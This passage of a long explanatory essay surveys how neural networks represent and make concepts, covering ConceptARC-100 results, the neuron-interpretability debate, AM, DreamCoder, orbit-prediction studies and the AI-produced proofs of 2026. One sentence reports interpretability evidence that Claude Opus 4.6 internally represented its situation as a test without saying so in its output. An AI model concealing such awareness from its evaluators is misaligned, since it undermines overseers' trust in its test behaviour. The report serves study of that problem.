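2. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" continue the pattern of variables. After A and B, the next is A again.
3. In the late layers, "retrieval heads" look up what A stands for in the current row, and the model answers "pen".

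Yang and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning depends on symbolic mechanisms. This partly supports Fodor and Pylyshyn, but the symbols came from training, not from a programmer, which weakens their fourth premise.

According to *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), language models trained from random weights on only this kind of task also develop symbol abstraction heads, so a trillion words of human writing does not seem necessary. In these models, the heads infer the rule from the example, and a second mechanism, which the study describes as a rotation, applies it to the new items. The study reproduced some, but not all, of the signs found in the large model.

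A variable like A is a minimal concept that means little more than "the same thing as before". But it lets a network apply one rule to both dogs and pens, which is the flexibility that the generality constraint requires. Tests on repeating sequences can't show whether the same heads also help models combine richer concepts, such as "bird" and "inside".

### ConceptARC-100

Puzzles about coloured grids use richer concepts. The original ConceptARC has only ten puzzles for each of its 16 concepts, too few to tell whether a network represents a concept such as "inside" or just something those ten puzzles happen to share. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) presents a puzzle generator and ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 puzzles with 100 for each concept.

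The program builds a puzzle from a layout, a way of selecting objects, and an operation. For example, it might draw a hollow yellow rectangle with red cells in and around it, select whatever lies inside the rectangle, and turn it green. If it instead selects objects above a reference object, the puzzle belongs to "above and below". The team checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. A separate person, asked to name the concept behind each puzzle, chose the intended one 96.75% of the time.

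Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. The researchers tested eight reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, and two small networks that they trained on the examples alone. One of these, VARC, has about 18 million weights, and the other is the Tiny Recursive Model. The table gives the share of correct grids for the three best reasoning models and the small networks:

| | All concepts | Center | Inside and outside | Same and different | Order | Count |
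|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.5% | 83.3% | 58.0% | 36.3% | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0% | 80.0% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.4% | 79.9% | 33.8% | 17.7% | 16.1% | 16.9% |
| VARC | 17.6% | 16.7% | 38.5% | 12.6% | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7.4% | 4.0% | 13.6% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 5.9% |

The reasoning models did best on puzzles whose answer depends on position and worst on those that required comparing or counting objects, but on the original ConceptARC, o3 had been better than people at counting. The new puzzles show a count as coloured stripes over the grid, which Mondorf and colleagues think may be harder to work with than the separate bars of the original. The eight models averaged 31% on the new set and 54% on the old one, perhaps because the old puzzles were in their training data.

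Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Even a solver that understood every rule would complete only 35% of the puzzles if it slipped on one grid in ten. But random slips can't explain Qwen's results. If it had a 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten about 1% of the time and almost never fail all ten. Its successes were concentrated in certain puzzles, so in many of the others it probably had a rule that works on only some grids. Most of the puzzles were solvable, since for 69% of them each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model.

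The team did not test the leading commercial models, which do far better on other puzzles of this type, or compare the models with people.

### What the puzzles look like from inside

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the models' activity right after the models read the third example. For each puzzle, they used eight different sets of examples and averaged the results, so that the details of any one grid would matter less. They then examined which puzzles the models represented similarly.

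In one puzzle, the solver recolours whatever is inside a box. A second puzzle shares the operation (recolouring whatever is above a line), and a third shares the concept (deleting whatever is inside a box). If the network's activity for the first puzzle is closer to its activity for the second, that is evidence of grouping by operation, and if it is closer to its activity for the third, that is evidence of grouping by concept. The separation score is the percentage of all such comparisons in which the puzzle with the same label is closer, with 50% expected by chance.

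| Label | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Intended concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selection | 57.7% | 54.8% |

The layout mattered most in Qwen's first layers, and the operation mattered most in later ones. The later result could be due to appearance, because puzzles that share an operation may look alike. To check, the researchers compared only puzzles that were very similar in features such as grid size and colours. The score for operation fell slightly, to 71.6%. Measurements of the grids' appearance, without any network, scored 60%.

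VARC's representations formed clusters that a person can interpret. One cluster contains puzzles from several concepts in which the solver extends the edge of an object. Within it, puzzles about objects inside a region lie apart from those about objects outside. So VARC, trained only on 4,800 examples, had learned something about both the operation a puzzle requires and where to apply it.

Mondorf and colleagues conclude that the models form shared abstractions of operations. That seems right, but the figures are weaker evidence about concepts such as "inside". In puzzles about "inside", the concept mainly determines which objects the solver selects, and selection had the lowest scores in both networks. Other concepts, such as "count", determine the operation, so the operations, which scored 73.4%, probably account for part of the 64.5% score for concepts. However, the measure compares the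 network's whole pattern of activity. If "inside" takes up only a few directions among thousands, the network could represent it clearly with little effect on the score.

This grouping may be humanlike, since people might well put the two recolouring puzzles together too. Nobody has asked them which two of three ConceptARC puzzles are most alike, as psychologists did with everyday objects.

The researchers did not change any of these patterns, and they say the link with behaviour is only a correlation. They suggest shifting a puzzle's representation towards a particular cluster, such as the one for recolouring, and checking whether the model then recolours. If it did, the clusters would have the same kind of support as the concept vectors for antonyms.

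A further experiment explains some of the failures. When the team trained VARC on 24 examples of each puzzle instead of 3, its accuracy rose from 18% to 77%, and the share of puzzles it solved completely rose from 2% to 58%, well ahead of every reasoning model in the study. The small network could evidently represent most of the rules, but three examples were too few for it to tell the right rule from others that also fit. It lacked the priors that make three examples enough for a person.

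### The argument over single neurons

For most of this work, researchers had given up on single neurons, but that changed in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons describe a language model's activity as compactly as sparse autoencoder features do. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) went further and argued that the field had misread its own evidence.

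Nick Cammarata, who helped establish the earlier view, works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. The standard example of a neuron that mixed unrelated things was one that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron responded to a V shape that cats' faces and cars share. In a preliminary survey of an open language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, positive or negative, so a neuron with a different job for each sign counts as two poles with one job each.

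Cammarata suggests that neurons seem to respond to unrelated things because they develop in steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. This is a little like a prototype in psychology, where a category has a clear central case and less typical ones around it. Smaller networks have broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, while larger networks have separate neurons for many kinds of car.

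The 90% figure depends on how much weak activity a researcher counts and on what counts as one thing, as Cammarata admits. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper from Goodfire, relies more on interventions. For every piece of text, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons that the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would have used in the parts they studied. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so a neuron has most of its effect when it is strongly active.

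They then tested whether a verbal description captures what a neuron contributes. An AI agent experimented on the neuron and wrote a description, and another model used only that description to estimate the neuron's activity at each word. The researchers then replaced the neuron's real activity with the estimate. In the range of strong activity, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the real activity. A vague or mistaken description would have repaired much less, so this result is considerably better evidence than a list of inputs that seem to belong together. Tigges and colleagues still say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

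In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

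A neuron that responds to both an apostle and a piece of software because their names share four letters has a single function, but it is doubtful that it represents a concept, since the two have nothing else in common. A neuron can be easy to describe and still represent only a word, a spelling or a habit of phrasing.

Even when each neuron has one job, a concept can be spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. This is closer to Hebb's cell assemblies, groups of neurons that represent something together, than to a single neuron for "bird".

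Critics doubt that the new results make large networks much easier to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction therefore requires examining more neurons as models grow, however clear each neuron is. According to Media Monitor, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

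The two sides disagree less than it appears from the titles, because Goodfire's evidence is about individual neurons and Hilton's objection is about the whole network. The interventions are good evidence that many neurons do something a person can name, which makes single neurons a reasonable place to look for concepts again. They don't show how thousands of these neurons work together when a model infers that a penguin lays eggs because it is a bird.

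Some of the largest interpretability teams have stopped trying to explain everything inside a network. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was also moving away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding networks, and that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult.

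Translating activity into ordinary language has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words and a second copy to rebuild the pattern from the description. The descriptions showed, for example, that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and other methods confirmed it. But training rewards descriptions that help the second copy rebuild the pattern, whether or not they are true. A readable description is therefore still a hypothesis that researchers have to check by changing the network.

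## Making new concepts

Researchers who look inside networks usually search for concepts that people already have, such as "antonym" or "inside". The originality that Rochester hoped for in 1955 was the making of new concepts. Whoever first singled out the prime numbers did this, whereas a child who learns what a prime number is acquires an existing concept.

Novelty alone is too easy a standard for a new concept. Perhaps nobody has ever thought about chairs that left-handed people bought on a Wednesday, but the idea has no use. A testable definition of a new concept is an idea that nobody had before, that shortens later work, and that people or machines reuse on problems other than the one that prompted it.

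Suppose four proofs each repeat the same 12-line argument, for a total of 48 lines. If a mathematician instead states the argument once, names it, and applies it in two lines in each proof, the total is 12 + 4 × 2 = 20 lines. With only one proof, the total would rise from 12 lines to 14, so naming the argument saves lines only if it is reused.

Under this definition, a new concept can be made entirely of known ideas. A prime is a whole number with exactly two divisors, and anyone who could count divisors already had everything needed to think of it. Awkwardly, nobody can apply the definition properly until some later work has been done. The definition also separates what is new to a machine from what is new to everyone. GPT-6 Astra's shorthand for its games was new to Astra and helped it plan, but people already had ideas such as extending and rotating.

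### AM and DreamCoder

Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote the best-known early program for making concepts. AM, described in Lenat's 1976 thesis, began with about 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It had no concept of a prime, but reached it roughly as follows:

1. AM worked out multiplication, and then the reverse operation, finding a number's divisors.
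2. One of its rules recommended looking at extreme cases, so it looked for numbers with very few divisors.
3. Only the number 1 has a single divisor. The numbers with exactly two were 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, and AM gave them a category of their own.
4. The category kept turning up in other patterns, which raised AM's estimate of how interesting it was.

AM went on to conjecture that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, though it could not prove anything. It also picked out numbers with unusually many divisors, the opposite extreme from primes. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied such numbers decades earlier, though Lenat at first thought the idea was new.

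In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's general description of AM did not match the details of the program, and that some important steps seemed to depend on code written specially for them. In an article the same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed AM's success to the way it stored concepts, as short programs in Lisp, a language that suits mathematics so well that a small change to one useful function often produces another. On either account, people had supplied a good deal of what AM seemed to discover. AM also eventually ran out of interesting ideas, because its rules suited the concepts it started with and it could not write new rules for the ones it had made.

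*DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that does add to its own language. It learns to write programs by alternating between three activities:

1. While "awake", it searches for short programs that solve the tasks it has been set.
2. In one kind of "sleep", it looks for pieces that its successful programs share and adds them to its language as new routines.
3. In another kind of sleep, it invents tasks and programs for itself, and trains a neural network on them to predict which routines a new task is likely to need.

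The second step applies much the same test as the example of the four proofs. A routine has to shorten the programs by more than the length of its own definition.

On tasks about lists of numbers, DreamCoder first learned a routine that keeps only the items meeting some condition. It used this to build a routine that finds the largest item, and used that to find the second largest, third largest and so on. A short program could then sort a list by finding each of these and putting them in order. The same program written in the original language would be far too long to find by trying combinations. The system also learned a template for laws in which a force weakens with the square of the distance, and could use it for both gravity and electric charge.

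DreamCoder made concepts that were new to it and reused them to shorten its later work. People already knew all of these concepts, and people chose the tasks. They also chose the quantities for the physics problems, such as mass and distance, whereas a large part of Newton's work was deciding that force was a quantity worth naming.

### Planetary orbits

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. This was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two objects:

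force = G × (first mass × second mass) ÷ distance²

In Newton's law of gravitation, G is a constant, and doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the force between them to a quarter. This force meets the definition of a new concept because the same law also explains tides and falling apples.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also finds the force behind them. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' paths very well. To find out what it had learned, they used a method they call an inductive bias probe, which works by giving a network a small amount of new information and watching how it generalises:

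1. Train the network to predict positions.
2. Train it a little further on a related task, here stating the force on a planet, with only a few examples.
3. Ask for the forces in other cases.
4. Use a program that searches for formulas to find one that fits the answers.

A network that already represented orbits in terms of Newton's law should be able to predict the other forces correctly after only a few examples. This network could not, and the formula that fitted its answers made no physical sense. Vafa and colleagues also found that models that did better on such probes learned new tasks more easily when those tasks depended on the same underlying rules.

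One objection is that the network didn't need the concept of force, because it only had to predict positions, and Kepler could do that with ellipses. Astronomers went without Newton's law for more than 70 years after Kepler published his first two laws, though they were clearly able to form concepts. The experiment is strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a deeper concept, but much weaker evidence about which concepts a network could form if its task called for them.

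*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a later study, supports this reading. It tries to explain why the failure persisted even with 20 billion tokens of training data. Treating positions as continuous quantities and adding noise during training led a transformer to fit ellipses properly. The researchers also limited the network to the immediate past, so that it could no longer work out the shape of the whole orbit, and this third change produced Newton's force.

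Simple arithmetic shows why this helps. If time passes in small equal steps, then approximately:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet moving along a line was at 10 and is now at 12, the time step is 1, and gravity gives it an acceleration of −1. Its next position is 2 × 12 − 10 − 1 = 13. Without the acceleration, it would be 14. A network given only the last few positions has to compute the acceleration, which for a planet means computing the sun's pull.

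A general-purpose network can arrive at something like Newton's force if people give it the right help, but here that help included some physics. The researchers supplied an assumption built into Newton's mechanics, that the next moment depends only on the present state and not on the whole history. They also knew which force to look for. As with AM, it is hard to say how much of the discovery to credit to the machine.

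### The mathematics of October and November 2026

Open problems in mathematics avoid part of this difficulty, because nobody knows the proof in advance. AI systems settled several of the most famous ones in the autumn of 2026. This doesn't by itself show that they made new concepts, since a proof can be correct without containing any notion that later work will use. The best evidence on whether they did comes from people who have studied the arguments.

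Outside experts have most closely studied the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis that OpenAI released in October. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which says roughly that the prime numbers never stray too far from their expected distribution. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but this one relies on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques contributed to the proof, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

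The full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a simpler relative of the problem. Stepanov's idea relies on a fact from school algebra, that a polynomial of degree D has at most D roots if repeated roots count each time. To show that an equation has few solutions, build a polynomial that has a root repeated m times at every one of them. Then:

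number of solutions × m ≤ D

If a polynomial has degree 100 and every solution is a root 10 times over, there can be at most 10 solutions. This limit falls if the number of repeats grows by a larger factor than the degree.

This doesn't carry over directly to the whole numbers. Mathematicians recognise a repeated root by the derivative, which measures how fast a function changes. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative 2(x − 3) are both zero at x = 3. Whole numbers have no derivative, so the proof builds a substitute from theta lifts, an established technique for turning one highly symmetrical function into another. It chains many lifts together, and each one acts like one more repetition of a root. To study the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 for primes up to a million.

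In Hofstadter's terms, this is a conceptual slippage, because "another lift in the chain" replaces "repeated root" and plays the same role in the argument. Both halves of the analogy were already known. Alpöge had steered the work towards a setting where the analogy might hold, and regards one of the ideas that led there as new.

Other mathematicians can't yet say much more about what is new in it. Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, is a 265-page working guide written with the help of three AI systems. Even in this guide, the central inequality depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. The original Lean proof has about 17 million lines. Five days after its release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, rewrote it in about 76,000 lines. An edition meant to be readable is longer, at about 300,000 lines.

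#### The exponent of matrix multiplication

OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication has more obvious candidates for new concepts. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications, and the exponent is the lowest power of n that any method can achieve, give or take an arbitrarily small amount. It determines how much more work a matrix twice the size requires:

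| Exponent | Method or expectation | Work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ordinary method | 8 times as much |
| 2.81 | Volker Strassen's method, 1969 | 7 times |
| 2.371 | Best method by 2024 | 5.2 times |
| 2.25 | The true value, 9/4 | 4.8 times |
| 2 | What many researchers expected | 4 times |

The proof has two halves. In October, OpenAI's model showed that methods can reach 9/4, and in November it showed that none can do better. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains the second half, which works by contradiction:

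1. Suppose that some method beats 9/4 by a fixed margin.
2. Consider networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, built from parts that each look at no more than three bits. The supposed method would let someone rebuild such a network more cheaply.
3. The same trick works on the cheaper network, and then on the one after that. If every round saved 10%, for example, 22 rounds would bring the cost below a tenth of what it was.
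4. But a separate theorem says that the cost of these networks can't fall below a certain level.
5. Enough rounds would take it below that level, so the supposed method can't exist.

The number 9/4 comes from the compression in step 2. A tensor is a table of numbers that can have more than two dimensions, and the proof assigns each tensor a value that behaves like a distance. In matrix multiplication, the tables share three indices, which form a triangle. The ratio 9/4 follows from the critical case, a tripod with three equal arms. The proof also uses objects called "sphere tensors".

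Proof by contradiction is ancient, and computer scientists have used networks for sorting and comparing for decades. The price is a better candidate for a new concept because it turns a question about how much work a calculation takes into one about distances. If it helps settle other questions about computational work, it will meet the definition. Maier describes this part as long and new, and at the end of November knew of no specialist who had publicly assessed it.

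People have made more use of the October half. Rafael Pass independently proved it in a different way, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended it to every field, meaning any number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They also proved that this kind of argument can't give a lower figure. Other researchers evidently understood the idea well enough to rework it within two months. But the idea came from applying Strassen's theory to polynomial multiplication, so they were mostly reusing a new connection within an old theory.

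The November proof reportedly has a second use. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, two outside mathematicians noticed that the theorem in step 4 settles an open question about circuits. That would reuse a result, though not necessarily a concept.

#### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

Even less information is available about the third result. A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions, and its diameter is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two corners that are farthest apart. The original Hirsch conjecture held that the diameter is never more than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, so its limit is 3, which is also its diameter. Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010 with a shape whose diameter exceeded the limit by about 5%. His result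 left open the polynomial version, which holds that the diameter is never more than some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and the number of dimensions.

Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an open online collaboration that tried to settle the conjecture in 2010. In November 2026 OpenAI's model found shapes whose diameter grows faster than any polynomial. The result is stronger than anyone had asked for because, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the diameter stays this large even if a single step can cross a face of many dimensions instead of one edge. The smallest of the shapes has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. Huiberts had not looked at the proof but accepted the result because a computer had checked it. With this kind of checking, mathematicians can know that a theorem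 is true long before anyone knows whether its proof contains a new idea.

#### Two readings of the proofs

On one reading, AI systems are extremely good at combining what is already in the literature. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. These figures are rough because Zador, who is not a mathematician, sorted the steps automatically, largely from file names. He compares the search for such a proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's search through possible moves, and writes that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the Riemann proof.

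On the other reading, this is concept-making in progress. Zador recalls that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao expected a problem like the Riemann hypothesis to require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The second seems to be roughly what happened. Human mathematicians also build nearly all their concepts from earlier ones, and a tool often gets its name and general form only after somebody notices that several proofs share it. The chain of lifts and the price on tensors could both later be named and generalized in this way.

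The first reading currently has better support, because the experts who analyzed the quasi-Riemann proof found known ideas in it. Their finding may not apply to the other three proofs. One could test this directly with the Lean versions by listing the definitions in the shortened Riemann proof that are missing from Lean's library of existing mathematics, then counting how many later proofs about other subjects use them.

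Some critics would reject even a good result on that count. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, had similarly argued in September that academic mathematics aims at understanding as well as answers. The Riemann proof is hard for people to read. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge's version in ordinary mathematical language runs to 60,000 pages.

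This is a reasonable standard for what mathematicians want, but it doesn't settle whether a machine has made a concept. If AI systems kept using some notion to shorten their own proofs, it would be a concept even if no person had grasped it. The absence of new concepts would be weak evidence that the systems can't produce them. Tao (2026) points out in *Math 2.0* that AI companies have concentrated on solving problems, which is only a proxy for the longer-term goals of mathematics. When people ask a model for a proof and judge the model by whether the proof is correct, they do little to encourage it to develop definitions that others might find useful.

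### General relativity from the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test of originality, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. Albert Einstein completed this theory in 1915, replacing Newton's force of gravity with the idea that matter curves space and time. The theory clearly meets the definition of a new concept, since physicists have used it to understand black holes and the expansion of the universe, neither of which Einstein had set out to explain.

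By 1911, most of the ideas and evidence behind general relativity were available. Einstein had published special relativity, which covers space and time without gravity, and had realised that someone in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds (43/3,600 of a degree) per century more than Newton's law predicts.

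The date also allows a precise check. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, but his finished theory gives about 1.7. A system that only repeated the reasoning of the time would get the smaller figure. If a system got the larger figure, and Mercury's 43 arcseconds, without adjusting its theory to fit them, it would be very hard to argue that it had only summarized what it had read. The result would show that a machine can make a major concept from ideas that were available to everyone, as Einstein did.

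Success wouldn't show that the machine had learned as people do, because it would still have read far more than Einstein had. The experimenters could also accidentally give away part of the answer, perhaps through a few modern footnotes in a reprinted book or a question that mentions gravity and geometry together. The researchers who got a network to find Newton's force knew which restriction would help, and anyone designing a system for this test would know which theory it had to reach. If the system proposed a thousand theories and a physicist of today picked out the right one, the physicist would deserve much of the credit.

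Failure would be harder to interpret. Much less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, so the system might fail for lack of training data. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed.

The test would be more informative if the system had to commit to a single theory and then apply it to something nobody had mentioned. General relativity implies, for instance, that a sufficiently dense star would let no light escape. Within weeks of the publication of Einstein's equations, Karl Schwarzschild found the solution that leads to this conclusion, although physicists took decades to accept what it meant.
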